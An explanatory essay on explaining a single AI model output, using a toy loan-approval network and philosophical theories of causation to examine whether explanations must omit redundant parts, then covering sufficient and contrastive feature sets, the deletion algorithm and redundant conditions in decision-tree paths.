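# Explaining why an AI model produced an output, and whether the explanation must be free of redundant parts

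## What it is to explain one output of a model

To explain a model's output is to say why the model gave that result for a particular input, such as approving a certain loan application. Explanations are needed because engineers do not write the rules of most modern models by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and it does not produce a description of what the numbers do.

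An explanation of a model's output can name a few inputs that were enough to produce it, or it can describe the whole computation. Many theories of explanation, and many of the methods that computer scientists have built on them, also require that an explanation contain nothing that could be removed without loss. This is the non-redundancy condition. Whether it is a good condition depends on what counts as a loss, which depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

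### Inside a network

Most current models are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) analyses the standard case, in which the function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's result is the neuron's activation, which passes to the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

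A component is any internal part of the network: a neuron, a connection between neurons, or (in language models) an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and for the pattern inside the model that encodes that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces this confusion to a failure to distinguish a representation's vehicle (here, the pattern) from its content (the property). It is safer to use "feature" for the input property (a field in a form, a pixel, a word) and "internal feature" for the pattern of activity.

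A made-up loan model illustrates all of this. It approves an applicant who has both a steady income and low debt, or who has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. Each feature is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. One neuron adds the income and debt fields and subtracts 1, so that its activation is 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. A second neuron copies the guarantor field. The output unit approves if the two activations add up to at least 1. The form also asks for a postcode, which has no effect on the result because every weight on it is zero. Suppose the model approves an applicant who has a steady income, low debt and a guarantor, and we want to explain why.

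### One output, a general behaviour, a justification

Explaining this approval is a narrower task than explaining how the model treats applicants in general. Bassan and colleagues call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. A feature that is necessary in a global explanation may be unnecessary in a local one. Determining the result for every possible applicant requires income, debt and guarantor, because if any one were missing, some applicant's result would be undetermined. But the guarantor alone is enough to determine this applicant's result.

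Neither job is the same as justifying the decision. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) work with a college-admission classifier in which a rich hometown counts as much as high grades for a student who has passed the entrance exam. One can explain exactly why that classifier admitted somebody and still think the admission unfair. Explaining an output also differs from stating the model's purpose. In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) imagines a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed. The father probably wanted to know whether they were expecting company, but if the two had been rewiring the house, the son's reply would have been right. Similarly, "because guarantors reduce the bank's losses" may tell us why a bank wanted such a model, but it doesn't tell us which facts about this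 applicant produced the approval.

### What a why-question leaves open

The porch light example shows that the same words can express several questions. Van Fraassen's other example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which may mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not something else, or why he ate it instead of handing it back. "He was hungry" answers the last question but doesn't explain the choice of the apple, since any fruit in the garden would have fed him. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic (the fact to be explained), a class of alternatives to that fact, and a relation of relevance that determines what can count as an answer. Asking why a model produced an output therefore requires stating the contrast, the parts that the answer may name, and the range over which everything else may vary.

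Philosophers call the alternative in a contrast the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes up the example of a famine in India, which is explained by the drought if the foil is India in other years, and by the government's failure to store food if the foil is other countries. Lipton proposes that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause that made the difference, meaning something that was present where the effect occurred and has nothing corresponding to it in the foil. For example, a runner's steroid use explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who also took them.

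We can compare our applicant with a man the model refused, who had low debt, an unsteady income and no guarantor. Low debt can't explain the different outcomes, because both applicants had it. That leaves two differences, income and guarantor, and the model would have approved him if he had had either a steady income or a guarantor. Lipton lists cases with several differences among the questions he had yet to answer with his model of explanation.

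When a model can only approve or refuse, it may seem obvious that explaining an approval means explaining why the model approved rather than refused. A language model has many possible outputs, so we have to specify the alternative. If it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", we can ask why it wrote Sydney rather than Canberra, or why it wrote the name of a city rather than a remark about the weather. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

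We must also specify which kinds of parts an answer may name. In an example that van Fraassen borrows from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. For a model, the parts might be the fields of the form, single neurons or words. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that, for inputs such as molecules and texts, this choice can determine whether a satisfactory answer exists. Suppose a classifier gives one label to three points joined in a line and another to three points joined in a triangle. If the answer may name individual links, no selection from the line can guarantee the line's label, because every selection also occurs in the triangle. If the answer must name points together with all the links between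 them, naming the whole line is enough, because the triangle's three points have a third link.

Then there is the range. Van Fraassen remarks that Hanson's experts cannot simply pool their answers: the planner holds the car's brakes fixed and imagines a different street, while the mechanic holds the street fixed and imagines different brakes. Explanations of models have the same structure, and here it has an exact form. A set of features S is sufficient for the output f(x) if, with the features in S held at their actual values,

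f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z in the range.

Whether a reason is sufficient depends on which inputs z are in the range. If the bank accepts no form from a person with an unsteady income unless a guarantor has signed it, low debt becomes sufficient on its own, even though the model hasn't changed, because every low-debt applicant has either a steady income or a guarantor. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a learned classifier chooses students for interview by the courses they took. The reason for one student's result is at first that the student did not take logic but did take probability and artificial intelligence. Once the range leaves out combinations of courses that the constraints forbid, probability is no longer part of the reason.

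A wider range can instead leave no explanation sufficient. Weinbauer and colleagues consider a review that says only "great". If an explanation is a stretch of text and the range includes longer reviews, even the entire review doesn't guarantee a positive label, because "not great" contains it. This can't happen with forms that have a fixed number of fields, because the whole form always determines its result. The problem is common with text and molecules. Nine of the ten datasets that Weinbauer and colleagues examined have at least one example that is contained in another example with a different label, so no classifier that reproduces those labels has a sufficient explanation for every case.

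Bassan and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the output must stay the same with at least some chosen probability rather than in every case. If debt and guarantor were each set to yes or no by a coin toss, a steady income alone would preserve the approval three times in four, which meets a threshold of 70 per cent but not one of 80 per cent.

### Sufficient, minimal, smallest, necessary

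Return to the strict definition and let all four fields of the loan form vary freely. There are sixteen sets of features that one could name, counting the empty one, and ten of them are sufficient. Most of the ten are padded. A minimal sufficient set is one that stops being sufficient if any part or group of parts comes out, and only two sets pass: the guarantor alone, and steady income with low debt. A smallest sufficient set has the fewest members of all. Every smallest set is minimal, but income with debt shows that a minimal set need not be smallest. (Bassan and colleagues use a formula of the same shape to make the point.)

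| Features named | Sufficient | Minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | yes | yes | yes |
| Steady income, low debt | yes | yes | no |
| Steady income, low debt, guarantor | yes | no | no |
| Steady income, low debt, postcode | yes | no | no |
| Steady income | no | no | no |

Darwiche and Hirth define a "sufficient reason" as minimal, whereas Bassan and colleagues allow it to contain redundant parts and treat minimality as an additional property.

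A feature is necessary for an output, in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. For yes-or-no features, this matches the everyday test of asking whether the result would have been different without it, because changing a necessary feature alone always flips the decision. Our applicant has no necessary features, because her two minimal sufficient sets have no member in common. Without her guarantor, her steady income and low debt would still be enough for approval. If her income were unsteady or her debt high, the guarantor would still be enough. Changing her postcode would have no effect. No single change would therefore reverse the approval. She would have to lose both the guarantor and the steady income, or both the guarantor and the low debt. Each of these pairs is a contrastive set, a minimal set of parts whose change can turn the output into a different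 one.

Cases like this lead Darwiche and Hirth to reserve the plain "because" for decisions with a single minimal sufficient set, so they would not say that the model approved her because of her guarantor. They would accept that it would have approved her even without a guarantor, because of her steady income and low debt. This use of "because" is stricter than most people's, but it keeps a listener from supposing that the guarantor was indispensable.

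### Irrelevant parts and duplicate causes

Two rows of the table look alike but should be distinguished. One explains the approval by steady income, low debt and postcode, and the other by steady income, low debt and guarantor. Both sets are sufficient and contain one unnecessary part, so a redundancy test that only checks whether the list could be shorter penalizes them equally.

The postcode is an irrelevant part. It belongs to no minimal sufficient set for any applicant, and it does not contribute to the output. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) uses Wesley Salmon's example, standard in philosophy, of a man who takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills prevent pregnancy in other people, but they do not help explain why he is not pregnant.

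The guarantor, on the other hand, would have secured the approval alone. The problem here is overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each would have been enough. In an example from Harding and colleagues with the same logical form as the loan rule, Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome and Rome is sunny, or if she goes to a tanning salon, and this time she did both. If she had skipped either the trip or the salon, the other would still have tanned her. The everyday test therefore wrongly implies that her tan had no cause.

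Most modern theories of causation repair the test by applying it in altered circumstances, though they disagree about which alterations to allow. If Alice had not been in Rome, the salon would have made the difference. If our applicant's income had been unsteady, having a guarantor would have decided the outcome, but no alteration of this kind would make the postcode matter.

The two faults mislead in different ways. Naming the postcode gives a false picture of the model, and an applicant who believed it might consider moving house or suspect the bank of discriminating by district. Naming the guarantor beside income and debt is accurate about what influenced the output, but she may conclude that she needed all three. Sometimes the person asking wants the redundant cause included. Harding and colleagues describe a man who finds his milk nearly gone after two housemates have each taken some.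 Either theft alone would have explained the nearly empty carton, but an answer that names both housemates is more useful to him because he wants to speak to whoever did it.

### From a short set to the whole computation

The shortest correct answer to our question is that she had a guarantor. The most detailed answer is the full computation. Her income and debt fields add up to 2, the first neuron subtracts 1 and has an activation of 1, the second neuron also has an activation of 1, and the two activations add up to 2, which clears the threshold of 1. Unlike the short answer, the computation shows that both routes to approval were active and that silencing either neuron alone would not have changed the result. Williams and colleagues describe this kind of mechanistic explanation as an account of parts and activities and of how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

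A full account of two neurons takes one sentence. A complete list of a large language model's weights and activations would be far too long for anyone to read, and it may not explain the output anyway. Van Fraassen argues that even an all-knowing being would not have an explanation just by knowing every fact, because facts become an explanation only when they answer a particular question. Critics of mechanistic theories make a related objection, that these theories imply more detail always makes an explanation better. Defenders reply that only relevant detail helps, and that a contrast determines what is relevant. Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, think that this reply needs amending, and that even the amended version lacks an account of how to decide which details are relevant to a given contrast. In the loan model, it is easy to decide whether the postcode is relevant,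 because its weights are all zero, but much harder to decide whether the guarantor is.

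## Whether an explanation must leave out redundant parts

The non-redundancy condition began as a fix for the philosopher Carl Hempel's mid-twentieth-century theory that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Wesley Salmon attacked this theory with examples of valid deductions that are bad explanations. One example is the man who takes birth-control pills. Another, which goes back to Henry Kyburg, is table salt that dissolves in water after somebody has cast a dissolving spell on it. We can deduce that the salt dissolved from the facts that all salt under such a spell dissolves in water and that this salt was under the spell, even though the spell had no effect.

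Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. As Baumgartner notes in *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* (2013), if A and B together are sufficient for E, then so are A, B and any other factor Z. A theory that requires only sufficiency therefore cannot exclude redundant factors. For example, our loan model approves every applicant who has a guarantor and lives in our applicant's postcode. That generalisation is true, but the postcode is as irrelevant to her approval as the spell is to the salt dissolving.

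The obvious remedy is to remove every premise the conclusion doesn't need, but whether a premise seems necessary depends on the laws among the other premises. If we remove the spell from the salt argument, we are left with a law about enchanted salt and a fact about ordinary salt, and it no longer follows that the salt dissolves. The spell seems necessary until we replace the narrow law with the broader one that all salt dissolves. Redundancy is easier to test for in AI models than in nature, because a model's weights and architecture are the complete law connecting its input to its output. Once the premises include that law, we can remove the postcode immediately.

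### Mackie's INUS condition

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the remedy in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), where he defined a cause as an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. Our applicant's steady income meets this definition. It is insufficient, because the model rejects applicants who have a steady income but high debt and no guarantor. It is a non-redundant part of a sufficient pair, steady income and low debt. The pair is unnecessary, because a guarantor would be enough without it. Low debt meets the definition for the same reasons. The guarantor is sufficient alone, which is more than the definition requires, and philosophers call such a condition "at least" an INUS condition. The postcode doesn't meet the definition, because any sufficient set that contains it stays sufficient without it.

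Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, treats the definition as a procedure. We write down true premises that entail the event, then remove premises as long as the conclusion still follows. Whatever we cannot remove is a cause. In his main example, a prince throws a cannonball and breaks a jar, and the premises cover the throw, the position of the jar, the lack of any interference and the laws of physics. Removing a premise means leaving open whether it is true, not denying it. If we remove the premise about gravity, the conclusion no longer follows, because gravity might be strong enough to bring the ball down before it reaches the jar.

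Strevens's procedure handles overdetermination better than the everyday test, under which nothing counts as a cause of our applicant's approval. We can begin with any set of true premises that entails the approval. If we begin with the guarantor and the weights, we cannot remove the guarantor. If we begin with steady income, low debt and the weights, we cannot remove either fact about her finances. All three facts therefore count as causes, but the postcode does not.

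Mackie's test for redundancy prevents us from putting duplicate causes into one set, but each can still count as a cause. Strevens considers two palace eunuchs who throw scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, each piercing the heart. On Mackie's account, both throws are causes of the death. Strevens prefers an extended version that also lets us remove details from within a premise, so that "the ball weighed two kilograms" can become "the ball weighed between one and ten kilograms". When we trim the description of one throw in this way, it fits the other equally well. The explanation then cites a single throw without specifying whose it was, which Strevens thinks captures our uncertainty about such cases.

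That solution would suit an applicant with two guarantors, since we could trim the explanation to "somebody guaranteed the loan". It does not suit ours. A guarantor and a sound budget are different kinds of fact, and the only description that covers both is something like "she met one of the bank's criteria", which tells her very little. (How abstract an explanation should be is a separate problem.)

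### Facts that merely accompany the output

Mackie's test also admits some facts it should exclude. In Strevens's version of a famous counterexample, a sultan orders horns to sound at the same time on both sides of the Bosphorus, and the soldiers on each side assemble when they hear theirs. The sound doesn't carry across the water, so the European horn has no effect on the soldiers in Asia. But given this arrangement, the premise that the European horn sounded entails that the soldiers in Asia assembled, and the conclusion doesn't follow without that premise. The European horn therefore passes the test as a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition.

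Strevens responds by also requiring that each premise describe something that influenced the event, or a law or background condition through which the influence ran. This requirement matters for software too. Suppose a programmer rewrites the loan rule so that the program checks income and debt first, and reads the guarantor field only if that check fails. Every applicant gets the same result as before, so the sufficient sets are unchanged and the guarantor alone is still the smallest. But our applicant passes the first check, so the program never reads her guarantor field. Her guarantor is now a backup, like the sultan's mother in another of Strevens's cases, who stands ready with a second cannonball in case the prince misses. A method that uses only inputs and outputs, and selects the smallest sufficient set, would explain the approval by a field that played no part in it.

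Many regularity theorists hope to define causation without using causal notions, so they avoid relying on influence and look for a stricter form of non-redundancy. In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk (2018) state the principle for rules that hold across all cases, rather than for explanations of one event. They hold that a structure of sufficient and necessary conditions reflects causation only if every element is needed to explain how the factors behave. In their example, a city has electricity if its wind farm is running and there is wind, or if its nuclear plant is running, which is exactly the form of the loan rule. An alarm also goes off whenever either plant is down.

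We can add the alarm to the loan example. Suppose the bank's software also prints a warning whenever an applicant has an unsteady income or no guarantor. Our applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, so the software prints no warning. The absence of a warning is sufficient for approval because it means the applicant has a guarantor. Since it is a single fact and cannot be shortened, it counts as a minimal sufficient condition even though it contributed nothing to the approval.

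Baumgartner and Falk, following earlier work by Graßhoff and May, deal with this by pruning twice. They first find all the minimal sufficient conditions, then remove any that the list doesn't need to cover every case of the effect. The approval has three such conditions: steady income with low debt, a guarantor, and no warning. "No warning" can be removed because everyone without a warning has a guarantor. The other two must stay because some applicants have only a guarantor and some have only the steady income and low debt. These two conditions make up the loan rule. Baumgartner points out that, in general, alternative causes survive the pruning because each accounts for the effect in some cases without the other.

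The warning is on the list only because we are inferring regularities from the bank's records. If an engineer intervenes to keep the warning off and lets the fields of the form vary freely, the model refuses some applicants, so "no warning" is not sufficient for approval under intervention. Explanations of models can usually rely on such interventions, but the problem remains for anyone who works only from recorded inputs and outputs.

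### Redundant rules and redundant factors

Baumgartner and Falk say that earlier regularity theorists, Baumgartner included, missed a kind of redundancy that appears when a system has several effects. Those theorists assumed that if each rule is free of redundant parts, then so is the collection of rules. The bank's software shows why this is false. Besides the approval rule and the warning rule, the following holds without exception:

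an applicant has a guarantor if and only if the software prints no warning, or the model approves her despite an unsteady income.

We cannot shorten this rule without making it false, but it adds no information because it follows from the approval rule and the warning rule together. Read causally, it is also backwards, because the approval would then be a partial cause of the guarantor. Baumgartner and Falk call this a structural redundancy and require the whole collection of rules to contain none.

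Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities*, argue that the reasons for strengthening Mackie's condition also justify an even stricter one. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, numbers their condition third among non-redundancy conditions. The first requires sufficient conditions to be minimal, and the second also requires the list of alternatives to be minimal. Zhang and Zhang model theirs on a condition from probabilistic causal modelling, where a causal graph has too many arrows if we could delete one and still account for the probabilities. For yes-or-no rules, the counterpart is that a rule must not use more factors than the effect requires.

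For example, a staircase lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. An indicator light glows when the left switch is up and the right one is down. So the lamp is on if and only if either the indicator glows, or the left switch is down and the right one is up. No part of this rule can be removed, so it satisfies the first two conditions. But the positions of the two switches already determine whether the lamp is on, so the rule uses one more factor than it needs.

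De Souter argues that regularity theories need the third condition. Without it, the same set of regularities can fit more than one causal structure, even in systems complex enough for the theory to tell those structures apart. But the condition can also exclude real causes. If the indicator were a relay that carried current to the lamp, it would be a real cause, and the condition would still exclude it. Boolean theorists usually reply that such examples are too simple, since a real relay can also fail or trip for other reasons. Zhang and Zhang think the same kind of reply protects their condition. It is less convincing for a neural network, where the input fixes every activation exactly unless an engineer intervenes.

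All three conditions, and the ban on structural redundancies, are meant to exclude things that play no causal role. In the loan rule, steady income with low debt is enough on its own, and so is a guarantor. None of these requirements removes either one from the rule because the other would also have been enough.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Computer scientists have taken up a definition that does remove duplicate causes. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, represent the world by variables and equations that determine some variables from others. They define an explanation relative to what the person asking knows, which they represent as the set of situations that she considers possible. In the basic version she knows the equations but not all the facts. X = x (one or more variables having particular values) explains a fact F if it meets four conditions:

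- EX1: F holds in every situation that she considers possible.
- EX2: In each of those situations where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of F.
- EX3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies EX2.
- EX4: She considers it possible that X = x is true and possible that it is false.

In the technical sense used here, X = x is roughly a "sufficient cause" of F if both are true and we can set some of the other variables so that F would fail if X had a different value but would hold if X kept its actual value. The definition also restricts which settings we may use. Because these settings may differ from the actual ones, the definition identifies causes in cases of overdetermination. But it also allows a cause to include irrelevant parts. Halpern and Pearl point out that if dropping a lit match is a sufficient cause of a forest fire, then so is dropping a lit match and sneezing.

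Their main example has two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In the first version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, and the person asking knows that nothing else could have started the fire. She considers three situations possible: only the first arsonist dropped a match, only the second did, or both did.

The first arsonist's match satisfies EX2. If he acted alone, there would have been no fire without his match. If both acted, his match would have made the difference had the other arsonist done nothing. It also satisfies EX3, because it is a single fact, and EX4, because she doesn't know whether he dropped it. The same reasoning applies to the second arsonist. The two matches together also satisfy EX2, but they fail EX3 because one match is enough to satisfy EX2. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, state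 that each arsonist is an explanation and the two together are not. This holds even if both of them dropped a match.

Now suppose that the fire needs both matches, and that lightning is another possible cause. The first arsonist's match alone no longer satisfies EX2, because he might have dropped it while the second arsonist stayed at home and lightning burned the forest. Naming both arsonists is now an explanation. Halpern and Pearl remark that identifying only one of them would start a search for the accomplice, which is a good reason to name both when the fire needed both matches. But a detective would also want to find the second arsonist when one match was enough, and in that case the definition prevents us from naming both in the same explanation.

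We can apply the definition to the loan by imagining an auditor who knows the model's rule and that it approved our applicant, but hasn't seen her form. Five combinations of income, debt and guarantor are compatible with approval. The guarantor is an explanation, and so is steady income with low debt. Steady income alone is not, because in one of the five combinations she also has high debt and a guarantor, and her income contributes nothing to the approval. Naming all three facts violates EX3, and so does naming the guarantor and the postcode. EX3 removes both the sneeze and the second arsonist, without distinguishing between them.

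EX4 causes a problem when the applicant herself asks for the explanation. She filled in the form, so she already knows what is in every field, and EX4 excludes them all. She doesn't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl's general definition lets an explanation include information about the equations, but it still requires that the person asking not already know the facts the explanation cites.

### Objections to the condition

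Johansen (2016), in *Regularity as a Form of Constraint*, agrees that a theory of causation has to separate causes from unnecessary extras, but argues that redundancy is the wrong test. He proposes instead that causes must together have just enough influence to ensure that the effect occurs. The bank's warning shows the appeal of this proposal, because "no warning" is non-redundant by the test of minimal sufficiency but has no influence on the approval. Influence also separates the guarantor from the postcode, which EX3 does not do because it tests only for redundancy.

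It is less clear that his proposal would let us name duplicate causes together, because steady income, low debt and a guarantor together seem to have more influence than is needed to ensure the approval. Johansen's later survey, *Taking stock of regularity theories of causation* (2021), concludes that philosophers have overrated the difficulty of facts that merely accompany an effect, and that redundant causes and omissions are the real threat to regularity theories.

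Harding and colleagues reject EX3 altogether. They treat an explanation as a message to a listener who has a choice to make. A "because" message is true only in situations where what it cites was a cause. The listener rules out the other situations and takes the action that now seems best. The explanation is good to the extent that the listener does better than they would have done without it. The choice can be practical, or it can stand for a general interest in knowing how to change the outcome.

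Their case against EX3 is the example of the two housemates who took a man's milk. The man, Bob, knows that Charlie, Dana or both did it, and he wants to confront everyone who took some and nobody who didn't. Harding and colleagues give him these pay-offs:

| Bob's action | Only Charlie took milk | Only Dana took milk | Both took milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Confront Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
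| Confront both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both housemates did take milk, and Alice, who knows this, has to decide what to tell Bob. The example does not specify probabilities, so suppose that Bob starts out thinking the three possibilities equally likely. If Alice says only that Charlie took milk, two possibilities remain, Charlie alone or both. Confronting only Charlie has an expected pay-off of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and confronting both has an expected pay-off of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose between them. Because both housemates are in fact guilty, he gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, which averages 0.5. If Alice names both, he confronts both and gets 1, so the answer that EX3 forbids is better for him.

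With these numbers, the short answer leaves Bob worse off than no answer would. Without an answer, his best option would have been to confront both, which would have got him 1. The short answer does even more harm if he thinks about why Alice chose it. Harding and colleagues model listeners who reason this way. In their example, a man forgets a friend's birthday and then arrives late to meet the friend. When told that the friend is cross because he was late, he infers that the birthday was not part of the reason, since otherwise the speaker would have mentioned it. By the same reasoning, Bob would conclude that Dana was innocent, confront only Charlie and get 0.

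Short answers can become preferable again when effort is counted. Harding and colleagues subtract from the value of each message the effort of producing and understanding it. In the example, naming both housemates is worth 0.5 more than naming one. Alice should therefore name both if the extra effort is below 0.5, and only one if it is above 0.5, even though a single name is less useful to Bob.

Bob's expectations also matter. Suppose he knows that Dana often takes his food and Charlie rarely does, and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Dana alone, 0.2 to both and 0.1 to Charlie alone. If Alice says that Charlie took milk, "both" is twice as likely as "Charlie alone", so Bob confronts both and gets 1, which makes the short message as good as the long one. But if she names Dana, he confronts only Dana and gets 0. EX3 treats the two short answers as equally acceptable, even though they lead to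 very different results for Bob.

Redundancy in this sense depends on the choice the listener faces, and it can lead a speaker to leave out a necessary cause. In another of their examples, a thatched house burned down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof only needs to learn that thatch was a cause, so it is better to leave out the drought if mentioning it has any downside. Under Mackie's test, the drought would count as a cause and stay in the explanation.

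### Irrelevant parts and duplicate causes

Harding and colleagues can reject EX3 and still exclude the postcode. On their account, "the model approved her because of her postcode" is false because her postcode was not a cause. But they take their definition of cause from other theories, and several of those definitions include a minimality clause. For example, Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause as a sufficient cause with no irrelevant parts, which excludes the sneeze. So some form of non-redundancy may still be necessary for deciding what the causes are, even if it is a mistake to require it of the explanation we give.

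Salmon's examples support only this weaker requirement. The objection to mentioning the spell and the pills is that they did nothing, whereas the guarantor did contribute to our applicant's approval. If we list all four facts about the applicant and remove them one at a time, we can remove the postcode at any stage. We can remove the guarantor only while steady income and low debt are both still on the list. If we remove low debt first, the guarantor has to stay, and steady income becomes redundant. Our only reason for removing one cause is that we have kept the other, and the same reason would have justified the opposite choice. Lewis observes in *Causation As Influence* (2000) that in symmetrical cases both candidates have an equal claim to be causes.

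There are still two reasons to leave duplicates out. One is economy, which Harding and colleagues can already account for through the cost of a message. The other is that a plain list can mislead our applicant into thinking she needed everything on it. (Bob would not be misled, because he already knows that either theft would have been enough.) But leaving out a cause can mislead the applicant too. If we mention only the guarantor, she may infer that her finances were not good enough, just as Bob would infer that Dana was innocent.

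A better answer is that she had a guarantor, and that her steady income and low debt would also have been enough. This fails a test that allows only one minimal sufficient set, but we can't shorten it without losing information. Suppose her guarantor asks to be released before she applies for the same loan again. If she was told only that the model approved her because of her guarantor, she will think she has to find another one. With the longer answer, she would know that she doesn't need one as long as her income and debt stay the same.

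## Finding a minimal set of input features

Before we can tell our applicant that her guarantor was enough, and that her steady income and low debt would also have been enough, we have to find those two sets of features. We can check all sixteen combinations of four fields, but thirty fields have more than a billion combinations, and a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The standard method avoids most of this work by starting with the whole input and trying to remove one feature at a time.

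### The deletion procedure

The deletion procedure needs a checker, which is any method of deciding whether a given set is sufficient, so that fixing its features guarantees the output whatever the others do within the range. It then works like this:

1. Let S contain every feature.
2. Pick a feature that has not had its turn, and ask the checker whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature for good. If not, keep it for good.
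4. Stop when every feature has had one turn.

Here is the procedure on our applicant's form, in two different orders:

| Turn | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Postcode: remove | Postcode: remove |
| 2 | Guarantor: remove, since income and debt still guarantee approval | Income: remove, since the guarantor still guarantees approval |
| 3 | Income: keep, since low debt alone doesn't guarantee approval | Debt: remove, for the same reason |
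| 4 | Debt: keep, since steady income alone doesn't guarantee approval | Guarantor: keep, since nothing else is left |
| Result | Steady income, low debt | Guarantor |

Whichever of the three relevant fields comes first decides the result. If it is the guarantor, the procedure removes it and then has to keep both of the others. If it is income or debt, both of those go and the guarantor stays. The guarantor comes first in 8 of the 24 possible orders, so a random order would produce the longer answer a third of the time. Both answers are minimal, and the procedure gives no sign of whether a smaller set exists. (Which of them to report is a separate problem.)

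One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Holding more of the form fixed only shortens the list of possible forms that have to get the same result. Suppose the procedure keeps a feature, but later removals leave a smaller set that would be sufficient without it. By monotonicity, the larger set the procedure had when it tested that feature would also have been sufficient without it, so the procedure would have removed it then. The procedure therefore never has to reconsider a feature it kept.

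Monotonicity also makes it easy to confirm that a set is minimal. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) point out in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that we only need to try removing each member on its own, because if removing a group left a sufficient set, removing any one member of that group would too. For the digit image, the whole procedure takes 784 checks, although there are about 10^236 possible sets.

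### What would have to change

The same checker can find contrastive sets, the minimal sets of features whose change can reverse the decision. Changing the features in a set Y can reverse the decision exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee that decision, so we can test Y by checking whether the other features are sufficient.

Six of the sixteen sets of fields on the loan form are insufficient: the empty set, income, debt, postcode, income with postcode, and debt with postcode. The two largest leave the fewest fields free to change. Holding income and postcode fixed leaves debt and guarantor free, and holding debt and postcode fixed leaves income and guarantor free. These two free pairs are our applicant's contrastive sets.

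Every sufficient set must share at least one member with every contrastive set. If they shared none, we could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive set while keeping fixed the features that guarantee that decision, which is impossible. The guarantor belongs to both contrastive sets. Steady income belongs to one and low debt to the other, so the pair also shares a member with each.

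We can work out either list from the other. Izza and colleagues call a set that shares a member with every set in a list a "hitting set" of that list, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. The contrastive sets {guarantor, low debt} and {guarantor, steady income} have only two minimal hitting sets, {guarantor} and {steady income, low debt}, and these are the minimal sufficient sets. In the other direction, a set that hits both {guarantor} and {steady income, low debt} must contain the guarantor and at least one of the other two features, so the minimal choices are the two contrastive sets.

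A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. The postcode is in no set of either kind. It also follows that a smallest hitting set of the contrastive sets is a smallest sufficient set, which helps find one when the contrastive sets are easy to list.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A decision tree tests one condition on the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches an output. The conditions along this path are easy to list and look like a ready-made explanation, which is one reason trees have a reputation for being interpretable. Izza and colleagues investigated how often these paths contain conditions that aren't needed to determine the output.

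One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a post:

- If the post is long, skip.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, read.
- If it is short, follows up an old thread and has a known author, read.
- If it is short, follows up an old thread and has an unknown author, skip.

For example, the path for a short follow-up post by a known author has three conditions. The condition on the thread is redundant, because a short post by a known author also gets read in a new thread. It is in the path only because the tree had to test the thread before it could test the author.

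For some rules, a decision tree will have a path with redundant conditions however its tests are ordered. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten sensors detects smoke. A tree can only check the sensors one at a time, and it must continue as long as they detect nothing. Whatever the order, there is a path on which the first nine sensors detect nothing and the last detects smoke. This path has ten conditions, but the last is sufficient by itself. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a path can be longer than a minimal explanation by a factor equal to the number of features.

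To measure how common the problem is, they trained trees on many public datasets with two learning programs, one of them designed to produce interpretable trees. With that program, and a limit of six questions per path, the share of paths with at least one redundant feature was 86 per cent for a dataset of car evaluations, 80 per cent for one of mushrooms, 33 per cent for the "adult" census data and zero for a dataset of handwritten digits. In the redundant paths of the car tree, an average of 45 per cent of the features were unnecessary. In some trees for more complex datasets, a path had over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

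Making the tree as small as possible doesn't remove the redundancy. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, which programs build to be both small and accurate, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths contained redundant conditions. One such tree, which classifies positions in noughts and crosses, has a path with conditions on five squares, although the contents of two of them determine the output.

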